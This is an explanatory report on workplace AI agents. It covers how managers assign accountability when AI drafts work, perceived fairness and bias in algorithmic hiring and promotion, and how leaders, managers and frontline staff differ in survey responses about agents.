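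When an AI tool wrote the draft, the managers who were supposed to sign it off gave themselves 59 of 100 points of accountability on average, their team 21, the AI 14, and leadership and others about 6. Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample. When a human wrote the draft, the team's share was about 12 points higher, but the managers' own share was only about 3 points lower.

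The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. These managers gave themselves 51 points when the AI was labelled a tool and about 9 fewer when it was labelled an employee, while the AI's share rose from 19 points to about 27. With the employee label, they also reviewed the documents about 16% less accurately and were more likely to request a further review, even when an unnecessary request would cost them money.

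This result needs confirmation, partly because the paper is a preliminary draft. In the team's initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked at companies that put agents on their organisation charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 managers in this group read each version. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern and found no sign that they did. But these companies may differ from others in ways the team didn't measure.

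Popular accounts have made the finding sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the shifts of 9 and 8 points without mentioning that they apply only to managers at those organisations. Rogelberg likewise describes managers in general as blaming the AI employee instead of themselves, but there was no clear evidence of this for most managers in the experiment.

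If the effect is real, it counts against some vendors' advice. Asana's head of research, quoted by Startups Magazine, says that organisations must treat agents like teammates, which he says includes defining responsibilities. A company that called agents teammates without defining responsibilities might make its managers feel less responsible. One manager whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed said that nobody would penalise an AI for a mistake, but also that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

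If a company wants to impose consequences, it has to reassign the AI's points to people. Suppose it did this in proportion to the points each person already had. Among managers at organisations with agents on their org charts, the manager's share would be 63% when the AI was a tool (51 of the remaining 81 points) and about 57% when it was an employee (42 of 73). The manager would still bear most of the consequences, including some for points she had assigned to the AI. Wiles and colleagues call this difference between perceived and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge".

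Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an autonomous AI more than its user, while the managers held themselves far more accountable than the AI. Any of three differences between the experiments could explain why the results seem to conflict. The managers reviewed drafts before signing them off, whereas the user in the hacking story had approved only the goal. The managers were also judging themselves, and they were rating accountability for a document rather than blame for a crime. If approval matters most, the clerk would bear most of the blame for a bad settlement she had approved, and less for one her agent had made alone. An approval step would then give her more control over the agent, but also make her easier to blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

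## Bias and fair treatment

When an AI system helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, its mistakes can fall more heavily on one group than another. In BCG's 2025 survey, 32% of workers counted bias or unfair treatment among their main concerns about agents. That answer combines two complaints that can occur separately, since a system can disadvantage a group without any member noticing, and people can feel cheated even when every group is treated alike.

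### Bias, random error and a sense of unfairness

Bias means treating one group worse than another for reasons unrelated to the work. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for jobs, and a system wrongly rejects 40 of them. If it rejects 20 men and 20 women, it is inaccurate but shows no bias between the sexes. If it rejects 10 men and 30 women, its overall error rate is still 20%, but it wrongly rejects women three times as often as men. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues saw only an overall rate of wrongful rejection, so they couldn't know whether a system's errors fell evenly across groups.

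People can also feel unfairly treated when no group does better than another. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of simulated job interviews with AI avatars, every participant is rejected by design, so differences in how fair people find the process can't come from differences in results. They might come from whether the avatar resembles the participant.

Outcome fairness concerns who gets what, such as how many men and women a company promotes. Procedural fairness is how fair people think the process behind a decision is, apart from its outcome. According to *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020), people consider a procedure fairer when it is consistent, uses accurate information and is free of the decision-maker's personal biases. Someone might trust software to be consistent and unprejudiced but doubt that it has enough information about them.

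### Less prejudice, or the same prejudice at scale

Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, found both views in a survey of 11,004 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. The Center ran the survey in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and asked how AI would compare with humans at four parts of hiring.

| Part of hiring | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure |
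|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all applicants in the same way | 47% | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Identifying well-qualified applicants | 27% | 26% | 23% | 23% |
| Seeing potential in people who don't perfectly fit the job description | 17% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Working out who would get on with co-workers | 13% | 16% | 43% | 28% |

The top and bottom of the table may both reflect the belief that software ignores what makes applicants different, and so treats them alike but misses the unusual candidate. Respondents opposed AI making final hiring decisions by 71% to 7%. Since 47% believed AI would treat applicants more equally than humans do, at least 18% (47 + 71 − 100) must have believed this and still opposed AI making the final decision.

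Most respondents (79%) said that racial or ethnic bias was a problem in hiring. Of these, 53% expected it to improve if employers used AI more, and 13% expected it to get worse. These groups are about 42% and 10% of all adults.

Good evidence supports distrusting human recruiters. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names. Names such as Greg Baker drew 50% more responses than names such as Jamal Jones.

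Hiring software can learn to prefer men. Amazon built a résumé-screening tool that marked down applicants for phrases such as "women's chess club captain" and for having attended certain women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the tool and says it never used it. A system can pick up such a bias by imitating past decisions or by learning from data those decisions have distorted. For example, if women leave a company sooner because its managers rarely promote them, a system that predicts who will stay may reject women. A biased system can also mistreat thousands of applicants, compared with perhaps hundreds for one prejudiced recruiter.

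Either AI or human recruiters can be more biased, depending on the system and the people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compares gender bias in human, AI and combined recruitment, notes that such comparisons are scarce. It also cites research in which gender bias persisted in some professions where people had strong preferences. Adding a human reviewer could therefore bring back some of the bias the software had removed.

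Pew's figures are nearly four years old, and newer evidence updates them only indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which workers were more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace, and more recent polls by YouGov and others asked which management decisions people would let AI make. None of these results shows whether people still expect AI to reduce discrimination.

A small study hints that some people may still hold the optimistic view. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers tried a system of several AI agents that explained hiring decisions and suggested improvements. They rated it much fairer than their past experiences of hiring, and many worried more about bias in human recruiters than in AI. However, the reported correlations imply a sample of only about 20 people. The comparison also favored the AI, because participants compared a system designed to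 explain decisions with their memories of how employers had treated them.

### Why an impartial process can seem unfair

Newman and colleagues report that Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. The analysts could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them. The head of the team concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions".

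Newman and colleagues attribute such reactions to what they call reductionism. People assume that an algorithm reduces a person to numbers, misses qualities that are hard to count, such as leadership, and can't put the remaining facts in context. On this account, the clerk objects because she expects the system to count the cases she closed without taking into account why she closed so few in March.

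In one experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Those who read that managers had chosen the workers rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.21 among those who read that an algorithm had chosen them. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (about seven compared with six) and gave as much weight to things like hours worked. But they thought it gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 compared with 5.43 out of 7), and this belief statistically accounted for part of the gap in fairness ratings.

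The researchers then tested the idea on 1,654 employees of a large private university, who read about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Those who read that an algorithm would decide rated the process 3.35 for fairness on average, and those who read that a human resources team would decide rated it 3.52. This difference is small. A randomly chosen employee from the second group would give a higher rating than one from the first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so employees were unenthusiastic about either arrangement.

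What the process measured mattered slightly more than who ran it. Descriptions that mentioned hours and profitability scored 3.30 on average, while those that mentioned leadership and potential scored 3.58, so a personnel team can evidently seem unfair too if it judges people on numbers like these.

Another experiment, with 189 participants, concerned annual bonuses. People considered processes driven mainly by an algorithm less fair than those driven mainly by humans, even when a human resources team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people were much happier to use a model when they had slight control over it themselves. An employee gains less from knowing that someone else may adjust the figures that determine their bonus.

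These experiments don't quite show what the paper's title suggests, because Newman and colleagues compared identical decisions and did not tell participants that the algorithm was less biased than the managers. The results show that people don't give software enough credit for impartiality to offset their other doubts. An employer that published good evidence of a smaller gap between men and women might get a better reception, and the researchers suggest studying systems that are explicitly described as ignoring race.

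### A promotion that nobody can explain

Suppose 100 men and 100 women at the clerk's company compete for 40 promotions a year, and the 40 strongest candidates are 20 men and 20 women. In a typical year, managers promote 25 men and 15 women. The company then lets an AI system score the candidates, and in a typical year 21 men and 19 women are promoted. The gap in promotion rates shrinks from ten percentage points to two.

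The clerk applies and the system rejects her application. The personnel department tells her that she scored 68 and needed 70, but nobody there can say why she fell two points short. The reason may be the months when she closed few cases because a supplier had gone bankrupt.

The new system is clearly better when judged by outcomes for the two groups. Women's average chance of promotion has risen from 15% to 19%, and the company now passes over fewer strong female candidates just to promote men.

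The procedure is harder to defend. It is consistent, and no manager's grudge can affect the score. But the clerk can't check or correct the system's information about her. Her old manager would at least have given her a reason, though it might have been false. A manager who thinks women make poor leaders can tell her she needs more experience. She may still find that fairer than an unexplained score of 68. If employers chose whichever process felt fairer to their staff, some would keep the more biased one.

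A small gap between groups doesn't prove that the system picked the right people. On average, a lottery would promote 20 men and 20 women, but they would include only 8 of the 40 strongest candidates. The company could similarly promote the right number of women while passing over the most qualified ones. Without an explanation, the clerk can't tell whether she was denied a fair outcome as well as a fair procedure.

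This system turns down 160 candidates a year, so most of the people who judge it will have been rejected. Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 review that found procedural fairness matters most to people whose outcomes are unfavourable. The company's board may see the gap as evidence of improvement, but most candidates will judge the system by its procedure, which gave them a refusal that nobody can justify.

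### Race, sex and experience of discrimination

People who expect discrimination from managers have more reason both to want an alternative and to suspect that software will copy those managers' bias. In Pew's survey, 64% of Black adults and 30% of White adults called racial bias in hiring a major problem. Among those who saw any problem, 20% of Black adults thought AI would make it worse, about twice the share in other groups. Still, more Black adults expected AI to improve the situation than to worsen it, and the pattern was similar for performance reviews. Women were more likely than men to say they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring (70% compared with 61%).

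The experiments show fewer differences between groups. In their first four studies, Newman and colleagues found that gender and ethnicity did not change how algorithms affected perceived fairness. However, the study of 1,654 university employees included only about 108 African Americans, so it could easily have missed a difference specific to them. Wang and colleagues found little sign that job seekers' preference for human involvement varied by sex, age or previous assessment by AI.

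Sex may matter more once people know that discrimination has occurred. In a British sample of 1,503 people, Bigman and colleagues found that men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Among women the difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The team had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

Race and sex are only rough proxies for having experienced discrimination. Many women have never knowingly lost a job because of their sex, and some White men have lost one because of their age. Bigman and colleagues do not establish whether people who suffer discrimination themselves would react more or less strongly if an algorithm were responsible.

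### What people ask for

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a meaningful explanation and the option of a human assessment from the start each raised the chance that job seekers would choose a system by about 13 percentage points, a little less than human review after a rejection did. An independent bias audit raised it by 7 points.

An audit was therefore the least popular safeguard, although it is the one best suited to finding bias. The clerk can't tell from her own refusal whether the managers promoted 25 men or 20. An auditor can see the pattern by comparing men and women, but needs enough cases. Even if sex made no difference, 40 promotions drawn at random from the company's 200 candidates would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 11% of the time. One year's split could therefore be due to chance, but the same split over ten years almost certainly would not be.

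Job seekers may have ranked the audit last because it would give them nothing to use after a rejection. The description also mentioned that an audit was available without giving its findings, so a sceptical applicant had little reason to be impressed. An appeal, by contrast, might win the clerk her promotion, but it would leave the scoring unchanged for everyone else and could widen the gap if men appealed more readily than women.

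New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process. Wang and colleagues point out that employers do not have to provide the alternative. The bias audit, which applicants are guaranteed, was the safeguard that job seekers in the experiment valued least.

An explanation may help less than employers expect. In another experiment by Newman and colleagues, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. Telling them what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice, made the process seem fairer when the evaluator was human but not when it was an algorithm. But a list of factors announced in advance is a poor explanation. The clerk wants to know why she scored 68, and the job seekers who valued a "meaningful explanation"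 probably had in mind reasons for their own results.

Some workers also want a named person to answer for the decision. None of these experiments tests the effect of naming someone on its own. Job seekers' strong preference for a human decision suggests that naming someone might help, but not if that person is as powerless as the loan officer. The clerk needs somebody who can look up the bankruptcy and change her score.

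### Whether employers escape blame

Bigman and colleagues tested whether people forgive discrimination more easily when software is responsible. Most of their eight studies described a technology company that hired almost no women. Participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and they answered on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
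|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 65 | 60 (difference not significant) |
| Negative view of the company | 54 | 60 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (men only) | 49 | 67 |

People were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination mainly because they thought it was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. In one study, participants read about either the algorithm or the specialist treating women in the same discriminatory way, and they rated the algorithm about twice as objective (51 compared with 25). This perceived objectivity could make discrimination harder to challenge, because colleagues may assume that a biased score has some factual basis.

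The finding that people are less outraged by discrimination from software than from a human depends on how they picture the software. When participants read that a company known for mistreating women had programmed it, they were as outraged as they were at a human. Contrary to the original result, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups can't explain the disagreement. The conflicting results make the weaker outrage look less reliable than the original team's eight studies would suggest.

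Weaker outrage at discrimination by an algorithm doesn't necessarily benefit the company. Participants already disliked the company that screened applicants by algorithm before they learned of any discrimination. The news raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 for the company that used a specialist. Bigman and colleagues emphasise this smaller rise, but the final level of outrage matters more to an employer, and it was no lower. The algorithm's company fared slightly better on the general negative rating, which covered blame, anger and whether it deserved punishment. Participants rated the two kinds of company side by side, which may have made the contrast more noticeable.

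Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who read about an algorithm were a little less outraged (6.16 compared with 6.60 out of 7). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the company to apologise, investigate and try to hire more women. A sample this small could miss a modest difference.

An employer may also get less credit for hiring more women if it uses an algorithm. Participants gave a company 42 points when an algorithm was responsible and 51 when a human specialist was. But the story said that the algorithm or specialist "systematically evaluated women more positively" than men, so some participants may have been reacting to favouritism. People might respond differently to the clerk's company, whose system narrowed the gap without favouring women.

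The strongest evidence that employers could escape blame concerns legal liability. In the study, men who judged a lawsuit for intentional discrimination considered the company less liable when an algorithm had rated the applicants. Their judgment was reasonable, because such a claim requires proof of intent and software doesn't intend to discriminate against women. But US law also allows claims based on a practice's unequal effect on a group, regardless of motive, and the study did not ask about these. Employers can still face legal claims over automated decisions. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that it had automatically rejected applicants because of their age.

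## How views differ between leaders, managers and frontline employees

The executive who buys an AI hiring system, the manager who uses it and the clerk it rejects have different things to lose when it makes a mistake. A few surveys have put the same question to people at every rank, and their results are more mixed than the common conclusion in reports on AI at work that leaders are enthusiastic about agents while their staff are wary. Many of the reports that reach this conclusion rely on surveys of only one group or compare answers to different questions.

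### The same questions at three ranks

BCG's June 2026 survey included 11,749 people, split almost equally between frontline employees, managers and leaders. It defines frontline employees as white-collar staff who manage nobody, so its figures leave out warehouse workers, cooks and couriers.

| Answer | Frontline employees | Managers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank AI-driven accountability among their top three concerns | 46% | 47% | 46% |
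| Say their company has no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Feel more mental strain since adopting AI | 37% | 37% | 48% |
| Enjoy work more since adopting AI | 57% | 65% | 77% |
| Use AI at least several times a week | 74% | 88% | 93% |

The figures for accountability and guidance cover the 8,849 respondents who used AI regularly and had heard of agents. BCG does not say how many of them belonged to each rank. If the three groups were equal, each had about 2,950 people. We can then estimate how much a gap between two groups would vary by chance, using the standard error of a difference:

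√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For guidance, the standard error of the difference between frontline employees and leaders is √((0.54 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.59)/2,950), or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap is 13 points, ten times as large, so sampling error can't plausibly explain it. For accountability, the standard error is also about 1.3 points, but the largest gap between any two ranks is only one point, less than the two standard errors researchers usually want before they rule out chance.

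The groups were probably not equal in size, because fewer frontline employees used AI regularly. Judging from BCG's figures on AI use, there could have been as few as 1,850 frontline employees and as many as 3,500 leaders. The standard error for guidance would then be 1.4 points, which doesn't change the conclusion. The calculation assumes that each group was a random sample of its rank, and it doesn't account for errors from the way BCG recruited respondents.

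BCG describes accountability as a concern "equally shared across all levels". A gap of two or three points could still exist, but a large one is unlikely among the people who answered. At least 26% of frontline employees and about 7% of leaders didn't answer because they weren't regular AI users, and their views might have been different. Leaders and frontline employees who are equally concerned may also worry about different things. A leader may be thinking of a regulator asking why the company let an agent settle claims, while a purchasing clerk may be thinking of an auditor asking her to account for $500.

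Managers and frontline employees gave almost the same answers about guidance, so the division is between leaders and everyone else. Leaders may know of rules that never reached their staff, or they may overrate rules they wrote. The leaders and staff surveyed may also work at different companies, since BCG did not match them by company. Only 33% of frontline employees said their leaders communicated clearly about AI, which is some evidence of poor communication.

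Leaders also say they understand agents better. In BCG's survey, 39% of leaders said they had only a limited understanding of what agents are, compared with around 60% of managers and frontline employees. These are self-assessments, and executives responsible for AI strategy may be reluctant to admit that they don't know what an agent is. Some 86% of leaders expected agents to be important within two to three years, compared with 57% of frontline employees.

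Leaders reported the most extra strain and also the most extra enjoyment. The two shares, 77% and 48%, add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of leaders must have reported both. Across all ranks, 52% said that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output. BCG does not break this answer down by rank, so it is unclear whether checking AI's work causes the leaders' extra strain.

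### People managers and their staff

EY (2025) surveyed 1,148 American desk workers in August and early September 2025, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 586 managed other people and 562 did not. Among non-managers, 65% worried about their job security when working alongside agents, compared with 48% of managers. Non-managers were also more likely to feel they were falling behind their peers in using agents (61% compared with 48%).

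The 17-point gap in job worries has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Age is also unlikely to explain it, because EY recruited similar numbers from four generations in both groups. Baby boomers, for example, made up 25% of the people managers and 23% of the others.

EY found that 53% of people managers were concerned that they might not be good at supervising teams that work with AI, and 82% expected managing agents to make their job harder. Among employees who managed nobody, 63% were hesitant to seek a management job for this reason.

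EY also compared respondents at vice-president level or above with those below it. Of the 902 below that level, 21% said their organisation had not clearly communicated its strategy on agents, compared with 9% of the 246 more senior respondents. The less informed group included many managers, as in BCG's survey. Only 562 people in the whole survey managed nobody, so at least 340 of the 902 must have been people managers.

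EY's survey shows that rank affects how threatened people feel, but none of the results in its release concerns decisions that agents make without approval. How much authority people would give an agent can't be inferred from how threatened they feel. A worker could fear for her job because she thinks the agent will decide well, and a manager who feels secure could still insist on signing every settlement.

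The consultancy Protiviti came closer to that question in August 2025, when it asked about 900 people how much autonomy their organisation envisioned for its agents. In Protiviti's *More Than 68% Percent of Organizations Expect to Have Integrated AI Agents* (2025), 31% of board members and top executives foresaw fully autonomous agents, compared with 17% of "mid-level and operational staff". But the release lists only directors, executives, vice-presidents and managers as respondents. Protiviti's *From Automation to Autonomy*, a web page on the same survey, calls the lower group "mid-level leaders" and puts their figure at 16%. The survey therefore compares two levels of management, and no frontline employees appear to have taken part.

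Protiviti's question was also about the organisation's plans, so a manager who expects fully autonomous agents may still dread them. Protiviti suggests that people in less senior roles are more cautious because they are closer to operational risks. That is plausible, but they may instead know less about the board's intentions.

Leaders also differ among themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), chief executives are generally more optimistic about AI than other top executives, and much more excited than executives below that level. A survey that groups them all as "leaders" will therefore show more enthusiasm if it includes more chief executives.

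### Surveys of decision-makers alone

Some of the most widely reported figures come from surveys that left out ordinary staff. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes one such survey, commissioned by the software company SAS, of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions at their organisation. About three-quarters trusted generative AI, but only 66% trusted agentic AI.

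Among their reasons for overriding an AI's decision, the decision-makers cited an insufficient explanation more than twice as often as a wrong output. They may reject correct answers that they couldn't justify to someone else. It could equally be that they can't tell whether an answer is correct without an explanation, in which case the two reasons are hard to separate.

Respondents trusted generative AI more than agentic AI in both the survey Semafor reported and an earlier SAS survey. This ordering is more reliable than the apparent doubling of trust in agents from 33% to 66%. SAS's *Study*, a press release on the earlier survey, gives 33% as the share who reported "complete trust" in agentic AI, whereas Semafor's 66% is the share who said they trusted it. The earlier survey, which the research firm IDC produced, also had a different sample of 2,375 people, according to Campus Technology's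 *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025).

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million for the consultancy Avanade. Pogorelec reports that between 54% and 59% of them, depending on which of five kinds of AI they were describing, said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. One of the five kinds was robotic process automation, which often follows fixed rules, so the figures do not show that more than half of these companies let agents make unsupervised decisions.

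Among these decision-makers, 87% said that AI projects needed quicker authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI. At least 79% of all respondents (0.87 × 0.91) therefore wanted both. In addition, 45% of the decision-makers believed that their staff used AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

In SAS's survey, 66% of decision-makers trusted agents, while in Workday's, 24% of respondents were comfortable with agents working without human knowledge. Workday's respondents were also decision-makers, along with software implementers. The 42-point difference is therefore between fairly similar groups who answered different questions, and doesn't measure a gap between bosses and workers.

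The same people can give very different answers depending on the question. In TeamViewer's survey, 70% of respondents were comfortable with AI taking action if they could step in, but only 11% preferred it to act without their approval. If TeamViewer had asked leaders one of these questions and employees the other, it would have found a large gap between the two groups even if their views were the same.

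The 37% of Avanade's respondents who saw confusion over ownership can't be compared with the 46% of BCG's frontline employees who ranked accountability as a concern, because Avanade's respondents described something that had happened at their company, while BCG's chose from a list of worries about the next few years. A leader whose company had just settled who was responsible for its agents might report no confusion but still rank accountability as a concern.

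BCG's surveys of executives and workers produced similar figures for concern about AI decisions, but the similarity means little because the questions differed. In *AI Radar 2026* (2026), a BCG survey of 2,360 executives, 41% put "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" among their top three risks. In BCG's 2025 survey of workers of all ranks, 46% were concerned about decisions without human oversight. The executives were choosing among risks of AI in general, including geopolitical instability and environmental harm, and their option combined control with understanding.

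INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026), an article on employers and employees in the United States and Hungary, reports that employees want to be able to override AI recommendations, while top executives focus on governance, data and customers. The two groups' answers are hard to compare, however, because the executives' priorities come from interviews, whereas the employees mainly answered a multiple-choice pilot survey that the researchers sent partly to their own university's students, alumni and contacts. An executive who talks about governance may well also want to be able to override AI recommendations.

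In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025), 61% of leaders said that their organisation was not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require a human in the loop, up from 45% a quarter earlier. Some of them may have been personally comfortable with agents, since the statement was about their organisation's comfort and policy. Even so, the result suggests that resistance to autonomous agents is not limited to staff.

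### Differences between functions and professions

An employee's function may matter as much as their rank. Among the frontline employees BCG surveyed, 88% of those in IT used AI at least several times a week, as did 85% in marketing, 83% in finance, 73% in purchasing, and 61% in operations and production. These figures measure only use, so they don't show that IT staff would let an agent settle a claim without approval. IT staff might be more cautious because they have seen how software fails.

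Executives of similar rank can disagree when they are responsible for different things. Protiviti's *AI Pulse Survey* reports that heads of human resources were the only top executives who did not name business value as the main driver of AI three years ahead. They were also less confident about readiness for AI than executives in other functions, and only 13% strongly agreed that the design of job roles was ready for it. Probably only a small share of the nearly 800 executives surveyed ran human resources, so the exact figure may be unreliable. Protiviti attributes the HR executives' views to seeing firsthand how complicated it is to redesign roles, pay and careers. However, an HR chief who thinks the company is unprepared may still be keen on agents.

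A study of software developers suggests that views differ between professions partly because their tasks differ. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft which parts of their work they did and did not want AI to handle. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were least willing to let it act autonomously in design, in work with other people, such as mentoring, and in tasks central to their identity. People whose jobs consist mostly of such tasks might appear hostile to agents in a general survey, even if they would gladly let AI do their paperwork.

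### Workers and the developers who build for them

Developers' choices affect how much say everyone else has, although developers hold no particular rank in the companies that use their products. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared what 202 US workers wanted from AI systems with what 197 developers would build. The workers rated tasks they knew well from their own occupations, and the developers rated the same tasks, which came from a pool of 171.

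Workers and developers rated the ideal system on twelve scales from 1 to 5, each with a trait at either end, and the researchers compared their ratings for each task. The two groups disagreed most over whether a system should be straightforward or polite. Workers wanted it to be more straightforward than developers did, by an average of 1.6 points across the 16 sectors of the economy where the difference was clear.

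Workers also preferred tolerant systems, while developers leaned towards strict ones. The gap on this scale was widest in community and social services (1.3 points) and education (1.1 points), where exceptions are common. Strict software can take away the discretion a teacher needs to accept a late essay without a heavy penalty, or a social worker needs when information about a client fits none of the boxes on a form.

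The two groups largely agreed that people should be able to challenge a system. If a worker can't dispute an AI's output, the developers may not have intended that. The employer may have configured the system so that frontline employees can't change its decisions.

The results for whole sectors depend on simulated people. Ranjit and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play workers and developers and rate 10,131 tasks. To check the simulation, they added the model to the panel of human workers as an extra rater. Agreement among the raters rose from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement still rose by 0.08 when the researchers randomly shuffled the model's ratings across tasks. So nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from adding steadier ratings, and the rest came from the model's knowledge of the tasks.

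The researchers repeated the comparison using only human ratings for the 171 tasks and found almost the same disagreement over politeness. That finding is fairly reliable, but the figures for particular sectors are less so. The developers were recruited through the survey site Prolific and worked in software, data and similar fields, but had not necessarily built anything that these workers used.

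Shao and colleagues had already found that workers expected to be more involved in their tasks than AI experts thought necessary. Ranjit and colleagues' results add a disagreement about how a system should behave, since they did not ask who should have the final say. For example, a developer could give the clerk a veto over every settlement and still annoy her with an agent that apologises at length before telling her about the $1,500.

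### Control over the agent

Compared with frontline employees, leaders usually have more say over which agents a company buys, use AI more often, say they understand it better and feel safer in their jobs. They may also have more to answer for if an agent fails. Each of these differences could affect attitudes, and comparing the two groups can't show which ones do. Studies of people who differ in only one or two of these ways provide better evidence.

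Views may well differ because some people have a say in how an AI agent is used and others don't. Lee and colleagues point out that the person who works with an AI system is not always the one who chose its level of autonomy, benefits from it or bears responsibility for its consequences. For example, a manager who removes the approval step from a refund agent knows why she did it and can restore it, while a clerk may discover the change only when a settlement appears in the ledger.

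*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), an interview study, describes teams that received a proactive agent, which could act without waiting for instructions. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it only minor tasks in internal chats, where they could correct its mistakes. Another participant thought a team should begin by giving an agent explicit instructions, because "if you don't trust it on reactivity, proactivity is very scary". Processes meant to keep people in control could still fail, depending on how the team's administrator set and explained the agent's permissions. Two colleagues of the same rank could therefore feel quite differently about the same agent if only one of them controlled its settings.

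Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide firmer support because they assigned slight control over a model at random. People given that control were much more willing to use the model, but the experiments did not compare ranks. If control alone explained why views differ by rank, leaders would probably also worry less about accountability, but in BCG's survey they worried about as much as everyone else.

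### Exposure to blame

One possible reason is that people who control an agent also tend to be accountable for its results. An executive who approves an agent may feel more secure because she can switch it off, but less secure because the board will ask her why she bought it. If the two effects were about equal, leaders and staff would report similar concern for different reasons. BCG's figures are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

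Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers to rate how responsible they felt for each of their tasks and to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI. They invited 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and analysed 448 after removing incomplete, careless and uninformative ones. They then sorted the descriptions into five levels of autonomy, from no role for AI to full automation.

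The researchers focused mainly on two steps on this scale. In the first, AI goes from giving advice to doing the work, but the developer must still approve it. In the second, the developer's approval becomes optional. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI take the first step. For the second step, the researchers emphasise other factors. Developers were less willing to make their approval optional on tasks they identified with, and more willing on demanding tasks.

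Accountability mattered even where developers still had to sign off, which is a little surprising because they could catch a mistake before it took effect. Perhaps they doubted that they could check work they had not done themselves, or disliked having to defend it. The study shows an association within one profession at a company that sells AI, and most of the developers who received the survey are missing from the analysis. It is still better evidence about blame than a comparison of ranks, because the developers shared an employer and did similar work.

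The way employers introduce AI can increase this fear. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a generative AI tool for human resources, one participant said the organisation told users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you," and asked how anyone could make employees use it on those terms. Some employees trusted the tool's answers anyway because it was an official company system, so they might rely on a wrong answer and be blamed for it as individuals.

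### Experience, and who gets it

Leaders may be more enthusiastic about AI because they use it more than their staff do, but the gap in use has been shrinking. BCG found that the share of frontline employees who regularly use AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 74% a year later, while the share of leaders rose from 85% to 93%. A survey of 112,000 people by the software company Culture Amp, reported in ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit*, found that top executives were only five percentage points more likely than other groups to be "power users". If experience were the main cause of leaders' greater enthusiasm, attitudes should be converging too. BCG could test this by repeating the same question about agents at each rank.

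Trust was 36% among respondents whose organisations were exploring agents and 95% among those further along. Workday attributes the gap to experience, but the two groups were different people. Computer Weekly describes those further along as looking to scale up their use of agents. People seldom expand their use of something they distrust, so the gap may partly reflect which organisations chose to continue.

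Selection alone could produce both numbers, even if experience with agents had no effect on trust. Suppose that 720 of 1,000 managers trust their organisation to use agents responsibly, 280 do not, and none of them changes their mind. If 80% of the trusting managers move beyond the exploring stage but only 10% of the others do, the advanced group will have 576 managers who trust their organisation and 28 who don't, which is 95% trust. The group still exploring will have 144 who trust it and 252 who don't, which is 36% trust.

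Bad experiences could exaggerate the difference further. If an agent loses a company's money and its managers stop the project, those managers never join the group that is ready to expand, so the survey would leave out many managers who lost trust in agents.

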